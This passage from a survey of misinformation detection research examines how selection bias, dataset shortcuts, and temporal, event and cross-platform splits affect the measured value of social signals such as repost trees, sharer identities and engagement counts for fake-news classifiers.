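The 2018 study has a similar problem. As Science News noted, the researchers did not read all the posts in full, so it is unclear what people meant by sharing a story. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people share stories mainly for social reasons, much as they gossip, so a retweet is poor evidence that someone believes the story.

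### What the records leave out

Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already spreading, so the posts they check are far from typical. Shahi (2025), in *Multimodal Misinformation Detection Using Early Fusion of Linguistic, Visual, and Social Features*, collected 1,529 tweets through fact-checking articles. The 1,273 false or partly false tweets averaged 4,768 retweets, and the rest averaged 4,333. Tweets in Li and Gao's election data averaged about eight retweets, with a median of zero. Differences in topic and date are not enough to explain a more than 500-fold difference in average retweets.

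This selection can make true and false posts appear to spread differently when they don't. Suppose there are 1,000 false claims and 1,000 true ones, and 10% of each are popular. Fact-checkers investigate all 100 popular false claims, because those could do the most harm, and 90 of the 900 unpopular ones. They investigate true claims only when something about them looks odd, which happens for 5% of them, popular or not. Their archive holds 190 false claims, of which 53% are popular, and 50 true claims, of which 10% are popular. A researcher who used the archive would conclude that false claims are about five times as likely as true ones to become popular.

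Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated this objection and collected their second sample to answer it. Three students investigated rumours that no fact-checking site had covered, and the results were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not produce the whole effect. But the students' candidates came from software that looks for rumours, so the sample still left out true news that nobody would call a rumour. A detector on a platform would constantly have to handle such news.

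Studies can also miss deleted posts. Choi and Ferrara could use only tweets that were still public. When Angermaier and colleagues requested the profiles of 6.9 million accounts that had recently tweeted, 6.5% had already been deleted, suspended or made private. If a platform removes the most harmful falsehoods first, false posts will look less popular than they were. They could look more popular than they were if the platform mostly removes spam that few people saw.

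Finally, the platform's decisions change the engagement that researchers measure. Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default for everyone only in 2016, near the end of the period the 2018 study covers, so the study's results may not apply to feeds controlled by a recommender. Engagement on such feeds can also change quickly. Angermaier and colleagues found that views per tweet for links to right-leaning outlets rose about 2.5-fold among the sensors between June and October 2024, but stayed flat among ordinary users. They could not tell whether X's ranking or its users' interests had caused the rise. A detector trained on view or like counts in June could have misclassified the same kind of post in October.

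Corrections also affect engagement counts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that posts got considerably less engagement after a note appeared. A false post may therefore have few reposts because people ignored it, or because a note slowed it down while it was spreading fast. Visible like counts may also influence what people like next, but measuring that effect takes an experiment.

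## Benchmark experiments on what social signals add to text

A social signal that is weak on its own could still improve a detector that already uses an article's text. Researchers test this with an ablation, in which they keep the articles and labels fixed, remove or scramble one input, and measure how much accuracy the detector loses. Ablations on PolitiFact and GossipCop, two of the most widely used datasets, suggest that the shape of the repost tree adds little there. The identity of the people who share an article adds more, although some of that gain may come from how researchers built the datasets.

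### What a loss of accuracy means

Suppose a detector that uses an article's text and its repost tree classifies 90% of articles correctly. If its accuracy falls to 80% without the tree, the tree was providing information that the detector could not get from the text. If accuracy stays at 90%, the tree may still be informative, because the text may contain the same information. For example, if every false article in a dataset has both a sensational headline and a long chain of reposts, and no true article has either, a detector could score 100% with either input alone, so removing one would not lower its accuracy.

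In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a general test for graph datasets. They remove the real links, link every pair of nodes, or link nodes at random, and they alter the nodes' features in similar ways. They then tune and train new models on each version, since a model trained on real trees might fail on scrambled ones simply because they look unfamiliar. If a model trained without the real links does just as well, the links probably add no useful information beyond the features.

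Coupette and colleagues tested whether the links and the features both matter in 13 popular datasets, none of them about misinformation. Both clearly mattered in only three. On one protein dataset, models did better with random links than with the real ones. A high score from a graph neural network is therefore weak evidence that the links helped.

### Five graph networks and one that ignores links

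Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, ran this kind of test on the repost trees that Dou and colleagues built. Each tree's root is an article, and the other nodes are accounts that shared it. There are 314 trees for PolitiFact, averaging 131 nodes, and 5,464 for GossipCop, averaging 58. Half the articles in each set are fake, so guessing would score 50%.

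The comparison model, a multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network that ignores links. It averages the features of all the nodes in a tree and predicts a label from the average. The five GNNs use the links in different ways:

- GCN is a graph convolutional network like the one in the earlier example with three articles.
- GraphSAGE averages a node's neighbours.
- GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.
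- GNNCL merges nodes into larger groups.
- GCNFN, based on the cascade model by Monti and colleagues, also receives the article's text separately.

Karn and Jensen trained each model ten times, holding out a different tenth of the articles each time.

| Model | Accuracy on GossipCop | Accuracy on PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| GCNFN | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
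| GAT | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GCN | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GNNCL | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
| Link-free network | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

Karn and Jensen report conflicting figures for the same models. The link-free network scores 93.87% on GossipCop and 80.93% on PolitiFact in their text, but 90.8% and 74.3% in their results table. The figures here come from the table, which covers every model and includes 95% confidence intervals.

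Karn and Jensen conclude that the link-free network matches or closely trails the GNNs. On GossipCop, their table supports this for four of the five GNNs, which lead by less than one point. The fifth, GCNFN, leads by 5.3 points, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. But this lead may come from the text rather than the links. GCNFN receives the article's text separately, whereas the link-free network averages the article with the other nodes, about 58 in total. A fairer comparison would give both models a separate copy of the text.

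The PolitiFact results are too uncertain to show clearly whether the links improve accuracy. The GNNs' accuracies range from 3.8 points below the link-free network's to 8.4 points above it, and all five intervals overlap with that network's interval. Each held-out tenth has only about 31 articles, so one article changes the accuracy on that tenth by about three points. The links could improve accuracy by several points without this test detecting it.

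### Scrambling the links

Karn and Jensen then rewired the links at random, keeping the features and labels unchanged. Accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90%, and most models still ended well above 70% on PolitiFact. Rewiring changes who seems to have passed the story to whom, but not how many accounts shared it or which ones. The experiment therefore tests only the shape of the sharing network, which had little effect on accuracy.

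One reason is that most of the trees are nearly stars. Over 75% of nodes are one step from the root. Karn and Jensen also calculated, for each tree,

normalised root degree = (nodes linked directly to the article) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of nodes, including the article. The result is 1 if everybody shared the article directly. It averages 0.77 on GossipCop and 0.61 on PolitiFact. When nearly everyone is one step from the article, passing information along the links does much the same as averaging over the whole tree, which is what the link-free network does.

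The trees are also estimates, because Dou and colleagues, like Monti and colleagues, had to guess who passed each story to whom. The trees' real shape could contain information that the estimates lack.

*Enhancing Rumor Detection in Social Media Using Dynamic Propagation Structures* (2020) also found that shape did poorly by itself. A classifier that used only the final shape of the tree was right about 56% of the time on both Weibo and Twitter data, close to the 57% that the best single cut-off achieved in the 2018 Twitter study. Text alone reached 93.2% on Weibo and 79.7% on Twitter, and adding a model of how the tree grew over time raised these figures to 94.3% and 83.6%. Some of that gain may come from timing, since *Hierarchical Propagation Networks for Fake News Detection* (2019) found that timing features separated fake from real news better than structural or linguistic features.

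### Shuffled features and the number of shares

In another test, Karn and Jensen kept the links but shuffled the features among all the nodes in a dataset, so an account that shared a true story might have the features of one that shared a false story. GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance on GossipCop, as expected if they depended on the features, but GCN and GNNCL stayed at around 80%.

Karn and Jensen suggest that these two models may have used the size or density of the tree, which differed between fake and real articles. A tree's density depends only on its size, so size and density give the same information. The size is the number of accounts that shared the article, so the models would have been using the amount of engagement rather than the shape of how the article spread.

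The arithmetic of the two kinds of network fits this explanation. Suppose that every account is linked directly to the article and that every node starts with the number 1, so the features contain no information. GraphSAGE averages neighbours, so every node stays at 1 however many accounts there are. GCN weights each link by 1/√(ab), where a and b are the numbers of links at its two ends, counting each node's link to itself. With four sharers, the article has five links and each sharer has two. After one round, their numbers are

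- article: 1/5 + 4/√10 = 1.46
- each sharer: 1/2 + 1/√10 = 0.82

The average over the tree is 0.95, compared with 0.63 when there are 100 sharers. GCN can therefore tell a small tree from a large one even when the features are useless.

If the models did use size, their 80% score is surprisingly high, since size alone could give only about 57% in the 2018 Twitter data. The most likely reason is that all of GossipCop's true stories came from E! Online, whose articles may attract a typical number of shares. Karn and Jensen also mention that the models may have overfitted to statistical traces left in the features. Training a classifier on tree size alone would help settle the question.

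Counts were much less useful on Telegram. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) classified news sites as unreliable, questionable or reliable. They tested a neural network that used no links, only data on how each site's articles spread, such as how many chats had shared them and how large the bursts of sharing were. It correctly classified 47% of the 1,222 sites in the test set, compared with 45% for always answering "questionable".

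### An artificial test in which structure helps

Karn and Jensen also checked that GNNs can use structure when it is informative. They created two classes of artificial graphs. In one, the nodes formed dense groups in which nearly every node was linked to every other, and in the other, they formed stars around a central node. Karn and Jensen could then control how useful the features were.

| Features in the artificial graphs | GNNs | Link-free network |
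|---|---|---|
| Clearly different in the two classes | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| The same features, shuffled among all nodes | Fairly stable | Chance |
| Different in the two classes, but 20% corrupted | Better than the link-free network | Worse than the GNNs |
| Pure noise | Well above the link-free network | Chance |

With noisy or shuffled features, the GNNs outperformed the link-free network by up to 20%. They can therefore learn from structure, so their failure to benefit from the links on GossipCop must have another cause.

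But the artificial contrast is far stronger than any between repost trees. A tree of 50 nodes always has 49 links, whereas 50 nodes that are all linked to one another have 1,225. Repost trees of that size for true and false stories can differ only in how the 49 links are arranged. A harder test would use two classes of artificial trees of the same size but slightly different depths.

### What the sharers' identities add

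The link-free network in Karn and Jensen's experiment still had one strong social signal, the tweets of the people who shared each article. In Dou and colleagues' data, each account's features come from its own tweets, so the average over a tree describes the sharers. Karn and Jensen credit informative text embeddings for the network's accuracy, but most of those embeddings come from the sharers' tweets rather than the article. Their results are therefore no evidence against using account histories.

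Scores from Dou and colleagues show roughly what each input adds. The models in this table all use word2vec, an older method of turning text into embeddings.

| Input | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Article text | 76.5% | 84.6% |
| Article text and sharers' tweets, without links | 81.6% | 93.9% |
| Article text, sharers' tweets and repost tree | 85.6% | 95.5% |

The sharers' tweets add 5.2 points on PolitiFact and 9.3 on GossipCop, more than the tree does. These gains are approximate because the text-only model also differs from the others in design and many of the tweets were probably posted after the article.

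The benefit of the tree looks larger here than in Karn and Jensen's rewiring test, especially on PolitiFact. Dou and colleagues trained on 20% of the articles, while Karn and Jensen trained on 90%. Links may help more when a model has few training examples, but PolitiFact has so few articles that the difference could also be due to chance.

Profile details, such as follower counts, were a much less consistent signal than tweets. One GNN that used them scored 95.1% on GossipCop, where the best text-only model scored 85.8%, but only 62.9% on PolitiFact, where the best text-only model scored 76.5%.

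Data on shared audiences can also improve on text alone. Keßler and colleagues linked two news sites if Telegram chats shared both of them more often than the sites' popularity would predict. They compared GNNs with a network that used the same features but not the links. With embeddings of the sites' articles as features, accuracy was 55% for the link-free network, 57% for GCN and GAT, and 63% for GraphSAGE. With only the spreading data as features, accuracy was 47% for the link-free network and 53% for GraphSAGE.

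Homophily was weak in this network, with a correlation of 0.22 between the reliability scores of linked sites. Predicting a site's reliability by averaging its neighbours' scores was 38% accurate, worse than always answering "questionable". The links became useful when a GNN combined them with information about the sites themselves. However, these results cover whole sites, and a shared audience may not help to separate one site's true articles from its false ones.

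### Combining text, images and social features

Shahi tested each input separately and in combination on the 1,529 tweets collected through fact-checking articles. Each tweet had both text and an image. The table shows the best F1 score for each combination.

| Input | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Images | 0.34 |
| Text | 0.43 |
| Social features | 0.44 |
| Images and social features | 0.48 |
| Text and social features | 0.50 |
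| Text and images | 0.54 |
| All three | 0.59 |

Shahi concludes that all three inputs helped. The best scores rise as inputs are added, but they stay low. Several models had a precision of 0.24, a recall of about 0.50 and an F1 of about 0.33. If the two classes were equally common, a program that gave every tweet the same label would get almost exactly these averages. The test data were therefore probably balanced, although 83% of the collected tweets were false or partly false. Random guessing on balanced data would give an F1 of about 0.50, so no single input did better than guessing.

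Social features also did not help consistently. The closest comparisons are between models that used text and images and similar models that also used social features. With social features, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.59 for models using CLIP and stayed at 0.54 for those using ALBEF, both systems that match images to text. It fell from 0.54 to 0.47 for models using a simpler image network. The gain with CLIP may be partly luck, because the table shows only the best of several models for each combination.

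Even a consistent gain would have been hard to interpret. Shahi's social features mix measures of engagement, such as the number of likes and retweets, with attributes of the account that posted the tweet, such as its age, followers, verification status and estimated likelihood of being a bot. They don't cover who shared the tweet or the pattern of its spread.

### When the text score is inflated

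The apparent value of a social signal also depends on the text model it is compared with. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits "Fake and Real News", a popular dataset on which text classifiers routinely score above 98%. The dataset combines 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

Verma first tested a classifier that used only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews" or "left-news", and not its text. It had a perfect F1 of 1.000 because the real and fake articles share no subject labels.

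The text also helped give away the labels, because the tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. But removing the tags and the duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

Most of what remained was house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real articles, while "video", "featured" and "getty" (from image credits) pointed to fake ones. When Verma deleted the 1,000 most predictive words, F1 was still 0.926. Training on just 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933, which suggests the difference between real and fake articles was very easy to learn.

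This skill was of little use elsewhere. Verma took three models trained on the collection and tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by PolitiFact. All three were less accurate than answering "real" every time, which would have scored 56%. The statements averaged 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the difference in length may partly explain the failure. A more powerful model, the small language model DistilBERT, reached an F1 of 0.9993 within the collection, but lost more accuracy than a simple word-based classifier when Verma tested both on subjects left out of training.

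An inflated text score can hide how useful a social signal is. If a text model already has an F1 of 0.98, adding a social signal can raise it by at most 0.02, however informative the signal is. GossipCop may have a milder form of this problem, since a text model can learn the house style of E! Online.

The same flaw can exaggerate the value of sharers' identities, because a model can recognize an outlet by its regular audience just as it can by its style. The 9.3-point gain from sharers' tweets on GossipCop is therefore harder to interpret than the 5.2-point gain on PolitiFact, whose labels come from fact-checkers. But the PolitiFact gain is only about 11 articles in a test set of 220.

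Neither dataset provides a fair test of tree shape, because most of the trees are shallow and all of them are estimates. The amount of engagement has hardly been tested, since most of these experiments mix it with other information or test it only by accident.

Random splits can also put articles about the same event, shared by the same accounts, in both the training and the test data. An ablation on such a split can show that account histories help to predict the labels in one collection, but testing whether they would help with new stories requires event-separated or temporal splits. Some results from those tests are more favourable to co-engagement graphs than Karn and Jensen's findings might suggest.

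## Tests on new events, later dates, other topics and other platforms

Twitter15 contains 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labeled "true", and 78 of them include his name. If a random split puts 60 of these tweets in the training data and 20 in the test data, a detector can learn that "paul walker" means "true". It will then get the 20 test tweets right without having learned anything about other stories.

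Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much such shortcuts had raised published scores. They compared ordinary random splits with event-separated splits, in which no news event appears in both the training and the test data. They tested eight existing detectors, of which four were text models such as BERT and four also used replies, reposts or user data. Each dataset had four classes of almost equal size (true, false, unverified and not a rumour), so random guessing would score about 25%.

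| Dataset | Accuracy of the eight detectors, random split | Accuracy, event-separated split |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0% to 89.2% | 30.5% to 42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7% to 90.2% | 28.8% to 44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3% to 69.2% | 37.3% to 43.4% |

On new events, the best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. The model by Bian and colleagues, which passes information both up and down the repost tree, had the highest score on each dataset on these events. It beat the best text model by 6.3 points on Twitter16 and 1.9 on Twitter15, and tied with it on PHEME. The tree and the replies may therefore have helped a little, but every detector was wrong more than half the time.

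The PHEME figures depend on few events. Wu and Hooi used a balanced sample of 973 conversations about nine events, and 96% of those conversations came from five of the events.

### Duplicate posts, event labels and merged sources

The shortcuts come from how researchers built the datasets. For Twitter15 and Twitter16, they searched Twitter for keywords from each fact-checked event. These searches return many tweets with almost the same wording, and some exact copies. Events with more than five of these similar tweets supply over 70% of both datasets.

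Deleting exact copies still leaves near duplicates, paraphrases, shared templates and traces of the source, according to *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, a 2026 comparison of detectors on two COVID-19 datasets.

Labelling whole events also introduces errors. The fact-checking site Snopes rated a claim about flight MH17 false because somebody had fabricated an image. The keyword search then found a tweet that linked to an authentic Reuters photo on the same subject, and Twitter15 labels that tweet "false" too. In a random split, a detector that has learned to label everything about MH17 false would be scored as correct on this tweet.

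Merging sources creates a shortcut based on social signals. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine tweets from several earlier collections to balance the classes. Every Twitter16 tweet from one of these collections, an early version of PHEME, is labelled "true". Reactions to those tweets arrived over about 185 hours on average, compared with at least 567 hours for tweets from each of the other sources. A detector could therefore learn to treat short-lived activity as a sign that a story is true, when it only shows which collection the tweet came from.

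To test how well a detector could do using only this shortcut, Wu and Hooi trained a simple classifier on how many comments and reposts a tweet received and how long they kept arriving. On new events, it was right 44.2% of the time on Twitter15 and 55.6% on Twitter16, better than all eight detectors. On PHEME, which has a single source, it was right 26.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

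This is also a rare direct test of whether the amount of engagement indicates truth. Using only the number of comments and reposts, the classifier scored 43.3% on Twitter16 and 23.2% on PHEME. The result doesn't support a strong link between popularity and truth, though a sample of 973 conversations can't rule out a weak one.

### Using the original poster's other tweets

As a remedy, Wu and Hooi proposed looking at a tweet author's other posts. In Twitter15, most of these authors had posted tweets of only one class. Their method, Publisher Style Aggregation (PSA), collects the author's tweets in the dataset, turns the words into embeddings and adds or averages them. A small neural network then extracts a description of the author's style, which the system combines with the text of the tweet it is classifying. PSA uses the identity of the person who posted the story, whereas most of the detectors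 described earlier use the identities of the people who reacted to it.

| Method, on new events | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight existing detectors | 42.8% | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| Best version of PSA | 61.8% | 64.9% | 46.3% |

PSA still scored 57.5% on Twitter15 and 60.7% on Twitter16 with only the earliest 10% of comments. When Wu and Hooi trained it on Twitter15 and tested it on Twitter16, it scored 64.0%, and it scored 60.8% when they swapped the datasets. They removed any shared events, but the datasets have the same design, so this is a fairly easy transfer.

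Part of the improvement came from the words of the replies. On Twitter15, a simple network that averaged the words of a tweet and its replies scored 48.7%, compared with 33.8% for one that used the tweet alone. On PHEME, adding the replies lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 32.6%.

The large gains from PSA are harder to interpret because they appear only on the two datasets with merged sources. Some tweets in those datasets came from verified news accounts, so a model could infer the class by recognising a news account's style. On PHEME, PSA gained only 2.9 points. An author's record is probably useful, but the gain on a live platform may be closer to the one on PHEME.

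### Training only on the past

A random split can also let a detector use information from the future. Suppose an account shares a false article in March and another article in June. If a researcher builds the co-engagement graph from the whole dataset, the two articles are linked during training, although that link did not exist in March.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, removed this advantage with a temporal split. They trained on the oldest 70% of articles, tuned the models on the next 10% and tested on the newest 20%. At each stage they rebuilt the graph using only the shares that had happened by then. When they tested DECOR, FANG, UPFD and the cascade model by Monti and colleagues this way, F1 fell by up to 8.6 points.

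Kim and colleagues found a much smaller loss on later dates than Wu and Hooi found on new events. The two tests used different datasets, and Kim and colleagues' articles had only two classes. Many outlets and regular sharers were probably also the same before and after the cut-off date, whereas in Twitter15 the most useful keywords stop working when the event is new.

The table shows F1 scores under the temporal split. GCN is a plain graph convolutional network that uses the co-engagement graph.

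| Detector | Information used | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 77.9 | 56.6 |
| BERT | Text | 81.7 | 69.1 |
| GCN | Text and shared audience | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| DECOR | Text and shared audience, adjusted for popularity | 84.7 | 85.7 |
| DAWN | Text and shared audience, adjusted for how early people shared | 89.8 | 93.0 |

On GossipCop, the shared audience raised F1 by 15.6 points, from 69.1 to 84.7. Accuracy rose by 11 points, equivalent to more than 190 of the roughly 1,750 test articles. On PolitiFact, F1 rose by only 1.3 points, and the graph network got two or three more of the about 120 test articles right than BERT did.

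These results are compatible with those of Karn and Jensen, who scrambled the repost trees but kept the same sharers for each article. A co-engagement graph depends on who shared each article, and that information can be useful even if the shape of the repost tree is not.

A temporal split doesn't remove every shortcut, however. On GossipCop, a detector could still be recognising E! Online's regular audience, which may stay much the same after the cut-off. The much smaller gain on PolitiFact fits this explanation, though 120 articles are too few to confirm it.

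### Giving early shares more weight

DAWN, which Kim and colleagues designed for the temporal split, relies on who shares articles first. Like Wu and colleagues, they found that most users with several shares had shared almost only fake articles or almost only real ones. This pattern was even stronger for early shares, defined as those within 30 minutes of publication for PolitiFact and within five minutes for GossipCop, and for users who made more than 80% of their shares that quickly.

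Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias; they suggest that people with strong opinions react faster to news that suits them. But an account that shares celebrity stories within five minutes may instead be automated or follow one outlet closely, and either would produce the same pattern on GossipCop.

Whatever the cause, a link between two articles is more reliable if early shares created it. For each link, DAWN counts the shares behind it in four groups:

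- early shares by users who usually share early
- late shares by users who usually share early
- early shares by other users
- late shares by other users

A small neural network converts the four counts into a link weight, w, between 0 and 1. During training, the system compares "clean" links, which join two articles with the same label, with "noisy" links, which join a real article to a fake one. Each comparison adds a penalty of

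max(0, m − (w_clean − w_noisy))

where m is the margin by which the clean link should be stronger. If m is 0.2, weights of 0.7 for the clean link and 0.6 for the noisy one give a penalty of 0.1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.3 give no penalty. A graph neural network then uses the adjusted links, along with the text, to classify each article.

DAWN's adjustment raised the clean links' share of total link weight from 72% to 82% on PolitiFact and from 93% to 95% on GossipCop. If links joined articles at random, the share would be about 50% on PolitiFact and 65% on GossipCop, so GossipCop's real and fake articles already had very separate audiences before the adjustment.

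DAWN's performance depended on both the timing information and the training penalty. When Kim and colleagues replaced the four counts with random numbers, F1 fell to 58.9 on PolitiFact and 79.7 on GossipCop, below the plain graph network's scores. Without the training penalty, F1 on PolitiFact was 76.5, lower than BERT achieved from the text alone.

DAWN would also need tuning for each new setting, since the best definition of "early" differed between the two datasets. The test articles were newer than the training articles, but an article from the start of the test period could collect shares until the end of that period before DAWN classified it.

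### From celebrity gossip to COVID-19

A detector could pass a test on later dates and still fail on a different subject with a different audience. In *A (More) Realistic Evaluation Setup for Generalisation of Community Models on Malicious Content Detection*, Verhoeven, Mishra and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on GossipCop and tested them on COVID-19 news from CoAID. Their GossipCop network had 17,617 articles and 29,229 users.

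Within GossipCop, knowing which users had engaged with an article was more useful than reading it.

| Method, tested on GossipCop | MCC |
|---|---|
| Article text only | 0.48 |
| Labels of other articles that the same users had shared | 0.72 |
| Graph neural network trained on the full network | 0.86 |
| Best graph neural network | 0.88 |

The second method looks up the users who shared an article and chooses the most common label among the other articles they had shared, without using the text. Its success may again be partly due to E! Online's regular audience.

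User identities from GossipCop are not useful for CoAID, which has different users. Every user in the graph networks therefore started with the same blank features. The networks could learn from the text and from how users connected the articles, but not from who a particular user was.

Several of the networks, including the best one on GossipCop, used meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks with a few labelled examples each, so that its weights become a good starting point for learning the next task. The tasks were small pieces of the GossipCop network. To test the models on CoAID, Verhoeven and colleagues adapted them using between four and 16 labelled articles of each class, then had them classify the rest.

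The highest MCC on CoAID was 0.17, from a model adapted with eight labelled articles of each class. The same model reached 0.14 when it started from untrained weights instead of weights trained on GossipCop, so training on thousands of gossip articles added only 0.03. A graph network given no CoAID examples did about as well as guessing.

High scores on GossipCop did not predict success on CoAID. The model that reached 0.17 on CoAID had scored 0.73 on GossipCop, well below the best model's 0.88.

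The test was difficult, since the subject, outlets, users and network structure all changed together. The remaining CoAID data also contained only about 50 fake articles, because many had disappeared from Twitter. Every user was anonymous, so the experiment couldn't show whether an account's record on celebrity news would help to judge what it later shares about a pandemic. A platform could use such records, because it can follow the same accounts across topics.

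Toussaint's master's thesis, *Content-agnostic cascade-wise ranking of Fake News on Online Social Media* (2022), had somewhat more success with the less ambitious goal of ranking tweets for fact-checkers to examine. His system uses no text. He trained it on FakeNewsNet and tested it on a different collection, MuMiN, where about 55% of its top 50 tweets were false, compared with 40% in random order. Fact-checkers using the ranking would find seven or eight more false tweets in every 50 they check, but nearly half of the top tweets would still not be false.

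### Which changes matter most for text

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduces a larger benchmark that varies one factor at a time. It contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated from 2017 to 2022. Each article has its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The detector is a text model, so the results don't directly test social signals, but they show which changes can make a detector fail.

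| New in the test data | MCC on familiar kinds of article | MCC on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Other topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Other publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
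| "Questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Performance did not drop on COVID-19, which is surprising given Wu and Hooi's results. In Twitter15, a model could guess the label from the name of an event, but here reliable and unreliable publishers had written about the same events. Familiar publishers also seem to have written about the pandemic in much the same style as before.

The drop across years was mostly due to 2017, the earliest year. A model trained on articles from 2020 had an MCC of 0.47 on articles from 2021 and 0.45 on those from 2022, but 0.34 on those from 2017. The researchers suspect that this is due more to changes in how the collection was put together than to changes in the publishers' style.

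Of the groups left out of training, right-leaning publishers were the hardest to classify. A detector trained only on articles from left-leaning and centrist publishers was poor at distinguishing reliable right-leaning outlets from unreliable ones.

The variety of publishers in the training data made a large difference. When the researchers kept only the most prolific publisher in each category, MCC fell by about 0.5 on new publishers, instead of 0.1. They still had hundreds of thousands of training articles, so a lack of data doesn't explain the larger drop. GossipCop has the same weakness because all its true stories come from one outlet.

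The labels in this benchmark are rough because they apply to publishers rather than to individual articles. The researchers read 157 articles from a range of publishers and judged only 30 likely to be non-credible. Twenty-six of the 30 came from publishers with poor ratings.

*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests text detectors on false statements that lack the usual differences in style from true ones. Its two new datasets come from question-and-answer collections, so detection requires factual knowledge. Existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

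Detectors built on the internal activity of language models may transfer better. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) looks for a "direction" in a model's internal numbers that separates false statements from true ones, then uses it to classify new statements. Accuracy fell by 5–10% when the researchers applied a direction found in the FACTORS dataset to the LIAR dataset, or the reverse. Directions found in a third dataset, AVeriTeC, were less reliable on other datasets, probably because many AVeriTeC claims make sense only alongside particular documents.

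### Differences between platforms

Platforms record different reactions, and the same reaction may not mean the same thing on each. In *MPPFND*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) searched X, YouTube and Reddit for claims that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and collected the comments, reposts and likes.

| Platform | Average posts and reactions per false claim | Average per true claim |
|---|---|---|
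| YouTube | 304 | 146 |
| X | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Reddit | 322 | 331 |

On YouTube, false claims had about twice as many reactions as true ones, while on Reddit there was almost no difference. A detector that learned on YouTube to flag anything with over 200 reactions would flag many true claims on Reddit and hardly anything on X. Some of the difference between platforms may come from how the data were collected. The broadest Reddit discussions have exactly 300 items for false claims and 200 for true ones, round numbers that may reflect a limit in the software.

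The emotions in comments differed between true and false claims on X and Reddit, but hardly at all on YouTube.

Zhao and colleagues then built a detector with a separate graph network for each platform. It combines the claim's text with the discussion's structure and the comments' wording, so the table doesn't show how much any one social signal helps.

| Discussion data added to the claim's text | Accuracy |
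|---|---|
| None | 67.1% |
| X only | 64.3% |
| Reddit only | 65.5% |
| YouTube only | 67.7% |
| X and Reddit | 66.9% |
| X and YouTube | 68.5% |
| Reddit and YouTube | 68.5% |
| All three | 70.5% |

The detector did worse with discussion data from X or Reddit alone than with no discussion data. Using data from all three platforms raised its score slightly, from 67.1% to 70.5%. The published scores imply a test set of about 500 claims, so the gain is about 17 claims. A GPT-4o model that used only the text scored 69.5%, about five claims fewer than the detector with data from all three platforms.

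This experiment shows that discussions on several platforms can help judge a claim. But the researchers split the claims at random and trained and tested on the same three platforms, so the results can't show whether a detector trained on YouTube would work on Reddit.

### Training on one platform and testing on another

There are few direct tests of this kind, and the term "cross-platform" can be misleading. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) reports "cross-platform generalizability", but explains that this means its training method works on each platform separately, not that one trained model works on all of them.

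Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025), in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, trained detectors on general news from Twitter and tested them on COVID-19 news from the Chinese platform Weibo, then did the reverse. They gave the models no labelled examples from the test platform.

| Detector | Twitter to Weibo | Weibo to Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "fake" | 63.4% | 63.0% |
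| RoBERTa (text) | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| Bian and colleagues' model (text and repost tree) | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Best of the eight existing detectors | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| FNDCD (Gong and colleagues' method) | 75.4% | 69.3% |

All eight existing detectors were less accurate than always answering "fake". As Gong and colleagues conclude, graph models generally did better in their tests than models that treat posts as a sequence. But the text model RoBERTa beat the model by Bian and colleagues in one direction and nearly equalled it in the other, so the repost trees brought no consistent benefit.

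FNDCD is designed to reduce the influence of training examples that mostly reflect the peculiarities of one topic. It uses two networks to estimate how well each story fits general patterns. One predicts the story's label, and the other uses the wording of the posts to predict which of them are linked. Stories that fit these predictions poorly get less weight in training, and the estimates and weights are updated together.

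The improvement is substantial, but FNDCD's published scores imply that it still wrongly flagged about 66 of the 146 true stories on Weibo and 83 of the 148 on Twitter. Its MCC was therefore roughly 0.46 on Weibo and 0.30 on Twitter.

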